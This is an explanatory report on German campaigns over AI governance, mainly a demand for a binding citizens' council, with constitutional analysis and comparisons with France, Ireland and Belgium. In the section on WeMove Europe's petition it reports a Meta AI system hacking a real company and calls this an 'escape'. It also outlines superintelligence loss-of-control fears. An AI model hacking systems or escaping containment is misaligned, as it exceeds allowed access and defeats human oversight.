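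These critics wanted a larger role for groups like their own, and Horstmann's association also has a commercial interest in open-source software. Their accounts agree on who was missing, but Menhard exaggerated when she wrote for KNA that Wildberger had completely ignored social questions about AI. The future of work was on the conference agenda, according to the Pforzheimer Zeitung, and Wildberger talked on the sidelines about a world without jobs. His remark about a "Team No" of doubters was still a poor invitation to people who had lost work or feared losing it.

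Before the summit, Wildberger conceded in heise online's *Wildberger* that he had done too little the previous year to talk with civil society, and said he wanted to strengthen the dialogue. During the summit, Euronews' *KI-Land bis 2030* (2026) reported that he wanted to bring people along on AI. The phrase suggests that the direction is already fixed and that the public needs persuading. A citizens' council would be worth the effort only if the government were willing to change direction in response.

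No minister or party is known to have publicly answered Fairness Jetzt's demand for a binding council. The "no positive response" that preceded the protest at the Digital Ministry could mean a refusal or no reply at all. The campaign has so few visible supporters that it has little means of forcing a reply. The government's general position on citizens' councils is easier to find in what happened in parliament.

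### Parliament's retreat from citizens' councils

The 2025 coalition agreement between the CDU, its Bavarian sister party CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) treats citizens' councils as a supplement to representative democracy but sets no subject or date for a new one. The Bundestag nevertheless closed its staff unit for councils that year, about three years after creating it, and cut the funding.

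Claudine Nierth, spokeswoman of Mehr Demokratie's national board, complained in *Soziale Ungleichheit* (2025), an issue of the association's members' magazine, that the new Bundestag president, Julia Klöckner (CDU), would not even talk with the association about democracy and citizens' councils. Nierth is a party to the dispute and does not report Klöckner's reasons. Klöckner's parliamentary group had voted against the nutrition council in 2023, so the closure was consistent with its earlier position.

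While Nierth was writing her editorial, a letter arrived from the SPD's two leaders, Lars Klingbeil and Bärbel Bas, Klöckner's predecessor as president of the Bundestag. They wrote that they valued the association's work but had been unable to influence the decisions directly. They said they were looking for new ways to preserve the agreement with the CDU/CSU that councils should remain possible.

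The SPD leaders' explanation is more convincing for the staff unit than for the money. The president heads the Bundestag's administration and has considerable influence over its organisation. But the budget needs a majority in the chamber, which the coalition lacks without the SPD. The party could have insisted on the funds, but only by risking a quarrel with its partner over a small item that few voters had heard of.

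Parliament can still set up a council without a staff unit, but it would first have to find money and people who know how to run one. The Left Party tried to restart the practice in autumn 2026. Its motion called for a council titled "Unity in everyday life – equal living conditions everywhere", and Hausding announced the debate for 8 October. The subject suits a cross-section of the population, since everyone can judge whether there is a doctor or a bus nearby. But the *Länder* and municipalities are responsible for much of this policy, and divided powers had already weakened the nutrition council.

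The motion was unlikely to pass from the start because of how the seats were distributed. In 2023 the SPD, the Greens, the Left and the Free Democrats (FDP) voted for the nutrition council, while the CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD voted against it. The FDP lost its seats in the Bundestag at the 2025 election, when the other three supporters won 269 of the 630 seats and the two opponents won 360. The SPD also normally votes with its coalition partner on opposition motions. A council on AI would face the same majority against it, so in this parliament its supporters would have to persuade the CDU/CSU, whose chancellor and digital minister want to move faster.

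### The objections and Mehr Demokratie's replies

The most common objection is that Germany already has an assembly with a mandate to decide, the Bundestag. Every adult citizen may vote for its members, but citizens do not elect the members of a council, who are drawn by lot. A council may resemble the population in age and schooling, but its members may still disagree with the voters they resemble.

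Mehr Demokratie has answered partly by example. In 2025 it organised a council on taxes and public finances in Erfurt with the taxpayers' association Bund der Steuerzahler and the tax justice campaign group Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit. Forty residents from all over Germany met for six days and agreed on 13 recommendations. They voted 36 to 2, with one abstention, for a reform that would tax large inheritances, including businesses, more consistently. *Die Zeit* reported that supporters of the FDP, the AfD and the Left had taken part, although their parties disagree strongly about inheritance tax.

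Nierth regards the results as proof that people can judge how tax money should be distributed. The results are good evidence that people with different politics can reach agreement when they have time and information. But the objection is about authority, and a competent group may still have no right to decide for others. The vote is also weak evidence of how many Germans would support the reform, because the organisers wrote to 2,000 people and received 100 replies, a rate of 5% compared with 11% for the Bundestag's council on nutrition.

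A better reply is that an advisory council does not reduce parliament's power, because parliament can reject its advice. Members of the Bundestag regularly listen to experts and lobbyists who have no mandate either, and a council gives them advice from a group they seldom hear.

Critics also point out that voters cannot punish a council for a bad decision, whereas a member of the Bundestag who supports an unpopular tax may lose their seat. Council members do not face re-election, which lets them recommend unpopular measures but also means they never have to answer for the results.

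Mehr Demokratie would answer this objection by putting a council's recommendations to a vote. It praised the small town of Osterburg in Saxony-Anhalt, where a citizens' council drew up recommendations and residents then voted on them in a local referendum. The Erfurt council similarly wanted citizens' councils to prepare binding, Swiss-style referendums on public spending above certain thresholds. This answers the objection well, because the whole electorate can reject what the council has written. It is much harder to do for AI, because Germany has no federal referendums and the EU controls the AI Act.

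The complaint about cost is easy to exaggerate, since a council costing three million euros would take up less than 0.3% of the Bundestag's own budget, which exceeds a billion euros a year. The FDP made a stronger objection when it said that the nutrition council told parliament what it already knew, because a council that adds nothing wastes money even if it is cheap.

A smaller council could save money. The Erfurt council had a quarter as many members as the nutrition council. Roman Huber, Mehr Demokratie's managing director, found that its 40 members brought in enough different perspectives, and none of them dropped out. But a smaller council would give small occupations even less chance of having a member. Mehr Demokratie also has its own interest in this question, since it helps run such councils.

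The objection about organisers and experts has the most evidence. Whoever words the question, chooses the speakers and plans the excursions can steer a council without telling anyone how to vote. The food bank visit influenced the nutrition council in this way.

In Erfurt the organisers tried to balance such influence by inviting experts with opposing views. Economists from two research institutes with different outlooks attended both weekends. Members could call experts to their tables at any time, and they often asked for the taxpayers' association and the tax justice group together to hear both sides. The organisers also included political orientation in their quotas, which the Bundestag had not done for its council on nutrition. These were sensible precautions, but the organisers still chose the subject and the experts.

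Balance would be harder to achieve on AI than on tax. Both sides in a tax debate can work from the same public statistics, but outside experts cannot check everything an AI company knows about its models. A council would need to hear from independent specialists who have tested the systems themselves, and from employers and employees as well as technology companies. Ministers face the same difficulty when they choose advisers, as the complaints about the Digital Summit's guest list show.

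In his own review of the Erfurt council, Huber considered fair taxes and finances too large a subject and thought it had been right to concentrate on inheritance and wealth taxes and on pensions. He thought wasteful spending and tax fraud required so much specialist knowledge that negotiations among the organisations involved would probably have worked better. By that standard, residents on an AI council could reasonably decide when an employer may replace staff with AI or what a performer's consent is worth, but technical tests for the most powerful models would be a poor choice of subject.

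The Erfurt council also shows that a campaign can hold a citizens' council without the Bundestag. Its organisers obtained addresses from the population registers of ten municipalities and attracted hundreds of media reports. But they failed to start the broad public debate they had hoped for or to get members onto the big talk shows, and no parliament had promised to respond to them. Fairness Jetzt could try the same with enough money and partners, but the government could ignore the resulting advice.

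The campaign wants the council's rules to be binding, so it gives up the best replies to the first two objections. Mehr Demokratie can tell a sceptical member of parliament that elected politicians or voters will have the last word. Under the campaign's plan, about 160 people chosen by lot would have the last word, and nobody could vote them out.

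## What other campaigners in Germany demand on AI

Unlike Fairness Jetzt, most campaigners on AI in Germany already know which rules they want, and they ask existing institutions, from town councils to the United Nations, to adopt them. They disagree about what the main danger is.

### An international ban on superintelligence

PauseAI Deutschland, the German branch of an international protest movement, calls for a treaty against superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, in its press release *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026). The treaty would pause work on the most powerful systems until governments can guarantee safety and democratic control.

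Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained the underlying worry in a Handelsblatt interview (2026). If people create systems more powerful than themselves and cannot control them, he said, they will have no more say over their own existence than chimpanzees do. Such systems would not have to be hostile to do harm, since people mostly destroy chimpanzees' forests because they want the land. But the comparison applies only if the systems would pursue goals that conflict with human interests and nobody could stop them in time. Experts disagree about how likely this is. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Forscher warnen vor Super-KI* (2026), more and more AI developers warn of human extinction, while other specialists find the warnings exaggerated.

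The detailed demand is in the Bundestag's lobby register, under the title PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026). It combines a ban on developing superintelligence with four instruments:

- An international safety authority approves training runs and assesses their safety.
- Technical thresholds determine which systems need this approval.
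- Independent testers examine a system before its release.
- International inspections establish whether everyone is keeping to the rules.

The entry does not specify the thresholds. They could follow the AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion word fragments would need 6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, three times the threshold.

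A fixed limit of this kind becomes outdated quickly, because developers learn to get the same performance from less computation. In its global proposal, PauseAI (2024) applied the limit to systems more powerful than GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that ordinary chatbots have long since surpassed. PauseAI Deutschland says it does not want to abolish today's AI, so its limit would have to be higher.

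The proposed authority is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons but leaves national governments to license reactors. An authority that approved training runs would therefore have more power than the IAEA. The largest training runs would be hard to hide from inspectors because they need tens of thousands of special chips and as much electricity as a city. But a finished AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so inspectors would have to intervene before or during training.

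PauseAI argues that individual countries, above all the United States, should pause at once, but cannot be expected to risk their competitive advantage for long if others carry on. Germany could achieve little alone, because none of the leading AI companies is based there. PauseAI Deutschland wants Germany to start negotiations with other EU states and partners such as Britain. These countries have some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Zeiss in Germany supplies the optics. Even so, a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading AI companies.

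The ban could end only with strong public approval and a broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely. Russell told Handelsblatt that an open letter he had supported set much the same conditions and was not meant as a call for a ban. He also conceded that it is hard to define exactly what "safe" means for AI.

Under the first condition, the ban stays in force while scientists disagree, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to build the technology. Unless the treaty says how much agreement is enough, a small group of sceptics could block superintelligence indefinitely. The second condition does not specify who "the public" is or how it would give its approval. Governments could use polls, referendums or votes in parliament. They could also ask citizens' councils, whose members would at least have heard both sides.

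About 90 people attended PauseAI Deutschland's rally at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November 2026, the day before the government's Digital Summit. The group has 15 local branches and says it has been in touch with more than 100 Bundestag offices since January. That is roughly one in six if each office belongs to a different member, though contact does not imply support. An international petition also drew modest support, with 1,000 signatures across several countries by 12 February, according to PauseAI Global's *1.000+ signatures and counting! Help increase momentum for the final week!* (2026).

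The group's most impressive figure is the 153 professors who signed an appeal for an AI safety treaty before the AI summit in New Delhi in February. They include Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest awards in mathematics. The signatures show that serious academics share the worry. But Germany has more than 50,000 professors, so the appeal is far from the consensus that the group itself would require for lifting the ban.

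PauseAI Deutschland can point to more sympathy from the government than Fairness Jetzt can. In September 2026 Chancellor Merz signed an international declaration on controlling the most advanced AI models, and Digital Minister Wildberger proposed an international supervisory authority modelled on the IAEA. His proposal is compatible with his calls for looser EU rules, since a government can want strict limits for a few extremely powerful models and fewer obligations for factory software. It is also easier for a minister to support a distant treaty than to give up power at home to a council.

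### A halt ordered by the EU

The campaigning organisation WeMove Europe and PauseAI run the petition *KI sollte uns dienen, nicht den Tech-Milliardären!* (2026) ("AI should serve us, not the tech billionaires!"), addressed to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the member states. They ask the EU to stop companies from developing systems with dangerous capabilities until the companies have shown independent assessors that the systems are safe. They also demand stronger data protection, liability for damage and support for a global treaty.

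The petition refers to an AI system from Meta that hacked a real company, and describes this as the third such escape within a few weeks. Some of these incidents happened while companies were still training or testing their systems, so a check just before release would have come too late. This supports the demand for earlier proof. However, nobody can fully test a system that does not exist yet. A workable rule would probably require companies to show before training that they can contain the system, and before release that it behaves safely.

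This would go well beyond the AI Act, which does not require companies to get a permit before training a model. The EU could require one from companies within its territory and keep unapproved systems off its market. But it could not stop a company from training a model in California and selling it elsewhere, and if that model escaped, Europeans would be exposed too. The petition's support for a treaty is therefore essential to its aim.

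WeMove Europe says its community has more than 700,000 members. This is the number of people it can reach across Europe, not the number who have signed this petition or live in Germany.

### Power, water and land

Other protesters object to the data centres where companies train and run AI. Klute, who described the February rally outside the Chancellery, reported in December 2026 that protest against AI was emerging in many places and that left-wing activists saw potential in it. Deutschlandfunk's *Der Kampf gegen KI* (2026) describes an international wave of protests against data centres, pollution and job losses.

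The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is building a data centre for 100,000 AI chips in Lübbenau, Brandenburg, with a planned power connection of 200 megawatts. At full load all year, it would use about 1.75 billion kilowatt-hours (200,000 kW × 8,760 hours), as much as 500,000 households using 3,500 kilowatt-hours each. Real consumption would be lower, because data centres seldom run at full load.

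Water use depends mainly on the cooling system. Evaporative systems use a lot of water but save electricity, while closed circuits use little water but usually more electricity. An operator can therefore reduce complaints about water use but worsen those about electricity use, or the reverse. The objection about land is strongest when a company wants to build on fields, and weaker in Lübbenau, where the site used to belong to a lignite power station.

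In *KI-Proteste 2026*, Januschewsky (2026) compared two protests held outside Germany within a week of each other in July. Just over a hundred people marched past the offices of AI companies in San Francisco. In Kronstorf, an Austrian municipality of 3,500 people, between 200 and 400 gathered at the building site of a Google data centre, equal to 6 to 11% of the population, though some may have come from elsewhere. Januschewsky, who advises businesses on using AI, considers it a serious mistake to treat the two as the same debate. He is right that a neighbour who worries about groundwater may have no objection to chatbots. But the two groups could want the same result, since a pause on the most powerful models would reduce demand for huge data centres.

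People who oppose a data centre have an advantage over the other campaigners, because the municipality usually has to draw up or change a land-use plan before anyone can build. Residents can object during this process, and in some *Länder*, such as Bavaria, they can force a binding local referendum. But they only have this influence in their own municipality, so if one town refuses, the company can look for another.

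### Consumer advocates and trade unions

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) accepts the AI Act and wants to improve its enforcement. *KI verbraucherfreundlich regulieren* (2024), an entry in the lobby register that vzbv updated in June 2026, demands that people be able to complain easily to the central supervisory authority and that a national competence centre provide the other authorities with technical expertise. It also calls on parliament to create an independent advisory board on AI so that supervisors take the interests of civil society into account.

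The argument for the board is that supervisors hear constantly from the companies they inspect and much less from the people affected. Suppose a bank's software rejects loan applications from one district unusually often. A single customer cannot see the pattern, but an authority that collects complaints can, and a board could press it to investigate. The board would only advise, so its influence would depend on who appointed its members and whether it could see the authority's records and publish its opinions.

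Associations would probably nominate the members of such a board, who would serve for years and monitor how authorities apply the law. Members of a citizens' council, by contrast, represent no organisation and disband after giving their recommendations. The board could later check what had happened to a council's proposals.

The German Trade Union Confederation (DGB), whose member unions represent more than five million people, has long called for stronger co-determination, the legal right of works councils to a say in company matters such as new technology. Employers already need the works council's agreement before introducing a technical system that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides.

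This right covers a good deal of AI, because software usually records who does what. But it was designed to address surveillance and fits other problems badly. In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they did there, and the court found no right of co-determination over monitoring. Works councils also have no veto when AI replaces people. In 2022 the DGB proposed extending co-determination, including to staffing levels and training.

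Ana-Maria Ioanid is the programmer whose employer closed her site and gave AI as the reason. Stronger rights of this kind might have helped her colleagues if they had a works council. Such rights would come too late for employees already dismissed and would do nothing for self-employed voice actors. Employers would object that a veto slows investment and that a competitor without a works council would not have to wait.

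### Which demands fit together

The table compares the campaigns on the harm they fear most, who should decide and at what level.

| Campaign | Harm feared most | Who should decide | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness Jetzt | Loss of work and of influence to US corporations | Residents drawn by lot | Germany |
| PauseAI Deutschland | Loss of control over superintelligence | Governments and an international authority | World |
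| WeMove Europe | Dangerous systems in the hands of a few billionaires | EU lawmakers, with independent assessors | EU, then world |
| Opponents of data centres | Use of power, water and land | Municipalities and planning authorities | Local |
| vzbv | Harm to consumers that authorities overlook | Supervisory authorities, with an advisory board | Germany |
| Trade unions | Job losses and surveillance at work | Employers and works councils jointly | Company |

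Many of these demands are compatible because they concern different decisions. Germany could negotiate a treaty on superintelligence, give works councils more rights and set up an advisory board at the same time. None would replace the others. A pause on the most powerful future models, for instance, would leave today's programming tools and synthetic voices on the market, so it would not protect the people who spoke at Fairness Jetzt's rallies.

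A binding council is harder to combine with campaigns that have already settled on an answer. A council might reject a pause, perhaps because its members expected medical advances from stronger AI or doubted that China would comply. If its decision bound the government, PauseAI Deutschland would lose its most important potential ally in the treaty negotiations. Conversely, once Germany had ratified a treaty with a ban, a German council could not permit a training run above the threshold, however clearly its members voted for it.

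An advisory council would be less risky for both campaigns. It could recommend that Germany seek a treaty, which the federal government has the power to do as part of foreign policy. If the council rejected the idea, PauseAI Deutschland could keep campaigning.

The unions have a different reason to be wary. Germany's constitution protects their right to negotiate pay and working conditions with employers, which lets them, for example, accept new software in return for a job guarantee. A binding rule written by residents from outside the company could prevent such a deal. Data centres raise a similar conflict. A national council might decide that Germany needs more of them, but the people who live beside a planned site would have little chance of a seat on the council.

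### Why few people take to the streets

The low turnout does not mean that few Germans are worried. In September 2026 the polling institute YouGov asked 2,161 eligible voters whether they would support a temporary halt to the development of especially powerful AI if experts seriously doubted that the risks were under control. According to *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report by the Protestant news agency epd, 64% were in favour, 20% were against and 17% did not know. Among Germany's roughly 60 million eligible voters, 64% would be about 38 million people.

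A pause had support in every political camp, from 72% of Green voters, 70% of SPD voters, 67% of Left voters, 63% of CDU/CSU voters and 61% of AfD voters. The CDU/CSU and the AfD opposed the nutrition council, so a pause may have a broader political base than a citizens' council does. But the question practically gave respondents a reason to say yes, namely serious doubts among experts. YouGov also asked it just after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning and the heads of leading AI companies had called for a slower pace.

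Other surveys found similar majorities for control. dpa's *Umfrage* reports that almost 90% consider worldwide rules on AI important or very important. In *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from the German digital industry association Bitkom, 92% want an emergency off switch for all AI systems and just under half fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Bitkom has no commercial interest in spreading that fear, which makes the result more credible. Still, respondents give up nothing by agreeing to an off switch, and these answers do not show who people think should write the rules.

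One explanation for the empty squares is that people do not believe the warnings. Fersen (2026), in *Die Verwechslung von Warnung und Werbung*, argues that much of the German public regards talk of superintelligence as Silicon Valley advertising. He considers this a mistake, because companies promise superintelligence as a product while critics warn against it. Bergt (2026), in *KI-Forscherin Theresa Züger*, presents a researcher who shares this suspicion. In her view, tech bosses who talk about the end of humanity want to shift responsibility, and society needs AI for the common good instead. Disbelief probably keeps some people at home, but it cannot be the whole explanation if nearly half the population fears extinction.

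People may also believe the danger is real but leave it to others, as Schmidt, PauseAI Deutschland's co-leader, once did. As a computer science student, he thought superintelligence was at least 50 years away and that somebody else would deal with it, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026). He changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared and he worked with AlphaFold 3, an AI system that predicts protein structures. He gave up his doctorate to become an activist.

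Many people also like using AI. In Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland* (2026), 58% of people aged 16 or over said they use it, and Bitkom (2026) found in April that 69% see it more as an opportunity and 27% more as a danger. Bitkom's *KI macht Spaß* (2026) reports that 77% of users enjoy AI, yet 32% of users and 58% of non-users would rather live in a world without it. People who use AI but would prefer a world without it have no obvious demonstration to join.

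In the April survey, when asked about the drawbacks of AI at work, only 22% said that their own job might disappear, while 62% said it was unclear who is responsible for mistakes. This is awkward for a campaign that started with jobs. Unclear responsibility is a good subject for a citizens' council, but it is less likely to make people protest than a dismissal notice or a building site next door.

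Organisation also affects turnout. On 12 September 2026 at least 18,000 people demonstrated in Berlin for climate protection, social justice and democracy, according to ntv's *Mindestens 18.000 Menschen demonstrieren für Zusammenhalt* (2026). That was 200 times the turnout at PauseAI Deutschland's November rally, but nearly 100 organisations had called for it, or about 180 people per organisation. London's AI protest in February, which PauseAI (2026) called the largest so far, brought together several groups and drew just over 300 people. In Germany, by contrast, Fairness Jetzt and PauseAI Deutschland held separate autumn rallies, on 31 October and 1 November.

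Like protests about AI, protests against cuts in social benefits remained limited in 2026. The protest researcher Dieter Rucht told Maier (2026), in *Forscher zu deutschem Protestpotential*, that conditions had been more favourable in 2004, when people demonstrated against the Hartz IV welfare reform. The benefit cuts in 2026 affect household budgets directly, which most people cannot yet say of AI.

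## Whether a citizens' council could bind the government

Fairness Jetzt demands a "legally binding" citizens' council, in the wording that Aktion Freiheit statt Angst published. This could mean that the state must hold a council, answer it, vote on its proposals or enact them.

Under Germany's constitution, the Basic Law (*Grundgesetz*), these duties need very different legal foundations. The most detailed analysis is *Rechtsgutachten zu den rechtlichen Rahmenbedingungen des Tätigwerdens von losbasierten Bürgerräten*, a legal opinion by the scholar Ziekow (2021) for Mehr Demokratie. The association campaigns for councils, so it had no reason to want the obstacles exaggerated. The table largely follows his findings.

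| Duty | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Hold one council on AI | A Bundestag resolution |
| Hold a council whenever enough citizens sign for one | A constitutional amendment |
| Debate the council's report | A Bundestag resolution, or a rule of procedure if councils become permanent |
| Publish what has become of each recommendation | An ordinary law |
| Give reasons for a refusal, or report by a deadline | A constitutional amendment |
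| Vote on a bill introduced by the council itself | A constitutional amendment |
| Put the council's proposal to a national referendum | A constitutional amendment |
| Enact whatever the council decides | At least a constitutional amendment; possibly barred altogether |

An amendment requires two thirds of the Bundestag's members, or 420 of 630, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the *Länder* governments sit. The SPD, the Greens and the Left, which voted for the nutrition council in 2023, are together 151 seats short in the Bundestag alone.

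### Holding a council and answering it

The Bundestag may organise its own work, so it can set up a citizens' council by simple majority, much as it appoints a commission of experts. A law could require it to do so. The Robert Bosch Stiftung (2025) studied the feasibility of writing public deliberation into the Climate Protection Act, and the law implementing the AI Act could contain a similar clause. But a later majority can repeal any ordinary law. A coalition agreement is weaker still, because it cannot be enforced in court. The current agreement promised further councils, but the coalition could not agree on one, according to Dingeldey.

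Citizens could also demand a council by petition. Ziekow suggests that 200,000 signatures should oblige the Bundestag to consider the request. This would need no constitutional amendment because the Bundestag could still refuse. He proposes about 500,000 signatures for an initiative that would force the Bundestag to hold a council. That would need an amendment because parliament would be carrying out a decision made outside it. The first option would suit a campaign such as Fairness Jetzt, if it could collect enough signatures.

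When the Bundestag sets up a council, it may also commit itself to debating the council's report. A committee can invite council members to present their results at a public hearing, but they cannot speak in the full chamber without a change to the constitution.

According to Ziekow, a law could require the Bundestag to publish which recommendations it has implemented and how, but requiring it to explain why it rejected the others, or to publish its report by a fixed date, would take a constitutional amendment. This seems strict, given that parliament would remain free to reject the recommendations. The restriction matters less in practice because the Bundestag can give reasons voluntarily, as the parties did in the final committee report on the nutrition council.

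If the federal government commissions the council, a law can require the government to report which recommendations it has accepted, rejected or not yet decided on. The law can set a deadline for this report but not for the decisions themselves, because the constitution protects the cabinet's internal deliberations from parliament.

The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2021) concluded in a short briefing on a proposed climate council that members of parliament may promise to "take into account" a council's recommendations. Members who promise this must discuss the recommendations seriously and consider them in their decision, but are not bound by them. The promise has some value if the debate is public, but a government with a firm majority can keep it and still reject every recommendation.

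### A duty to vote

Under Article 76 of the Basic Law, only the government, the Bundesrat and members of the Bundestag may introduce a federal bill, so a citizens' council cannot. Its draft could still be put to a vote if a parliamentary group, or 5% of the members (32 people at present), introduced it as their own. Opposition groups regularly put texts before the chamber. In March 2026, for instance, the Left tabled a motion on AI by Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026), *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Taking the social risks of AI applications seriously").

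This route needs no change to the law, and it would force the parties to take a public position on the council's exact wording. But the sponsors could alter the text, and the majority could vote it down.

The Bundestag could probably also resolve in advance to vote on each recommendation separately, as long as it did not commit itself to a result. Such votes would have shown which parts of the nutrition report had a majority. A vote for a recommendation such as "introduce a levy on AI" would not create law, because officials would still have to draft the rules on its rate, exemptions and collection.

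A national referendum faces a higher barrier. Article 20(2) mentions "elections and other votes" as ways for the people to exercise state power, but the articles on legislation give voters no part in making federal laws. The Basic Law provides for hardly any popular votes except those on redrawing the borders of the *Länder*.

Calling the referendum advisory would not solve the problem. In a 1958 case about atomic weapons, the Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens exercise state power even in a non-binding vote. Bavaria's constitutional court struck down the state's advisory referendums in 2016. It doubted that politicians who had called a referendum would ignore the result.

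Ziekow considers a citizens' council less of a threat to parliament's freedom than a yes-or-no vote by the electorate, because a council is a small group that discusses a question and writes recommendations. But he warns supporters against advertising it as "Germany in miniature" or as the mouthpiece of the population. Elections have that function under the constitution, so these slogans weaken the argument that a council is merely advisory, even though they make it politically attractive.

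### A duty to enact

A council whose proposals automatically became law would conflict with several articles of the Basic Law. Under Article 77, the Bundestag adopts federal laws, and Articles 77 and 78 give the Bundesrat a say in whether they become law. Article 38(1) protects the free mandate of members of the Bundestag, who are not bound by orders or instructions and are subject only to their conscience. A law that ordered them to approve the council's draft would breach Article 38(1).

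The Bundestag could not avoid the conflict by handing its power to the council either. Article 80 allows it to authorise the federal government, a minister or the governments of the *Länder* to issue detailed regulations, but does not mention councils.

Ziekow also objects to a binding effect that exists only in practice, arguing that parliament may adopt a council's proposals after examining them but may not signal beforehand that it will follow them. By this standard, even a resolution promising to adopt the council's rules unchanged would be unconstitutional.

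The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste) is less concerned about political pressure. *Zum Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“* (2023) examines Friehe's argument in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that the nutrition council violated the Basic Law. One of his objections was that members of parliament would have to justify themselves if they rejected the council's advice. The service replied that they face such pressure from voters, parties and the press all the time. The constitution guarantees that members can decide freely, but it does not have to make the decision easy for them.

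Friehe also objected that 160 people would gain privileged influence over other citizens. The service answered that council members, like invited experts, receive only an opportunity to influence the Bundestag, which may ignore them. This is a good defence of an advisory council but not of a binding one, whose members would have more power than other citizens.

Supporters of a binding council could reply that everyone has the same chance of being drawn. Ziekow does not consider a theoretical chance an adequate substitute for the equal vote that citizens have in elections and referendums. The disagreement is about what political equality requires. A lottery gives considerable influence to the few who are drawn and leaves out almost everyone else, whereas every voter takes part in an election, although one vote rarely decides anything.

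In an earlier paper on new forms of participation, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages (2018) asked whether a chamber drawn by lot could make binding decisions. According to the Constitutional Court, an unbroken chain of legitimation must connect the people with those who exercise state power. Voters elect the Bundestag, the Bundestag elects the chancellor, and the chancellor selects the ministers. A lottery breaks this chain because neither the voters nor their representatives choose the chamber's members.

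A mixed chamber might be acceptable if elected members kept control. In a ruling on appointing officials, the court required that members with full democratic legitimation make up most of the majority behind the decision. Under that rule, in a hypothetical chamber of 60 elected members and 40 drawn by lot, a proposal passing with 51 votes would need at least 26 from elected members.

Parliament would probably have to amend Article 20 itself for a body whose members were mostly chosen by lottery. Article 79(3), known as the eternity clause, forbids amendments that affect the principles in Article 20, including democracy. Parliament may modify these principles but not abandon them. The amendment's validity would therefore depend on whether democracy can include unelected lawmakers.

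The research service found arguments on both sides. Elections involve all voters and let them remove representatives, and widespread use of lotteries could make political parties unnecessary. But elected members are not legally bound by their voters' wishes either, and a lottery may reflect the population more accurately. In 2018 the service found no case law or legal literature on the point. A council with power over one narrow question would probably have a better chance in court than a general lawmaking chamber. Letting the Bundestag overrule the council would improve its chances further, but would make it less binding the easier it was to overrule.

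### What other countries have done instead

Before France's citizens' convention on climate met in October 2019, President Emmanuel Macron made a political promise to submit its proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to put them into effect by decree. The convention's 150 members produced 149 proposals in June 2020. Macron immediately rejected three, including a 4% tax on large dividends and a speed limit of 110 km/h on motorways.

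Counts of what happened to the rest differ widely. The government said it had adopted about 100 measures in full or in part. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre put the share adopted unchanged at about 10%, or roughly 15 proposals. Much of the gap comes from whether weakened measures are counted. The convention wanted an extra tax on cars weighing more than 1,400 kg, and the government introduced one starting at 1,800 kg. The convention also wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took less than four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours.

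The number of adopted measures also depends on when they are counted, since some came through budgets or decrees and others through the law of 2021. Such a count gives small and large changes the same weight. In February 2021, the members rated the government's use of their proposals 3.3 out of 10 on average.

Macron could not carry out all of the convention's proposals alone. He wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the constitution, as the convention had proposed, but it was never held because the two chambers of parliament could not agree on the wording. Chancellor Merz would have the same difficulty. His cabinet could introduce a council's draft as a government bill, but he could not promise that the Bundestag and Bundesrat would pass it.

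Irish governments have held referendums after citizens' councils. In slides on democratic reform, Schader-Stiftung (2025) presents this combination as a model for Germany. Ireland's constitutional convention had 66 members drawn by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. In 2013, 79% of them supported same-sex marriage, and 62% of voters approved it in a referendum two years later. A later council of 99 residents and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and in 2018, 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

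These are the best-known successes of citizens' councils, but voters have also rejected councils' proposals. On the day they approved same-sex marriage, 73% voted against a proposal from the same convention to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates. In March 2024 large majorities rejected two amendments on family and care that originated in a council on gender equality. The government had changed the council's wording, so the result does not clearly show what voters thought of its advice.

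Irish citizens' councils do not bind the state, because the government and parliament decide which recommendations go to a binding referendum. They never held a referendum on lowering the voting age to 16, although the convention had recommended one. Ireland also has a practical reason for using councils that Germany lacks. Every amendment to the Irish constitution requires a referendum, so a council helps politicians prepare a vote they must hold anyway.

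In Belgium, the parliament of the German-speaking Community, a region of about 80,000 people, created a permanent system of citizens' councils by ordinary decree in 2019. A standing group of 24 residents chooses subjects and convenes councils of 25 to 50 people drawn by lot. Members of parliament and the responsible minister then discuss the recommendations with the council in public. The politicians must state whether they will implement each recommendation and explain any refusal, and they return later to report on progress.

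The first councils dealt with care for the elderly and inclusive schooling. A right to an answer makes it harder for politicians to ignore a report, a clear advantage over the German procedure. The answers are weaker evidence of how far the councils changed policy, since a government may accept a recommendation it already planned to carry out. In a small region, members can also meet the responsible politicians more easily than in a country of more than 80 million. If Ziekow is right, the Bundestag would need a constitutional amendment to adopt the duty to give reasons that the Belgian parliament introduced by decree.

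### A permanent chamber drawn by lot

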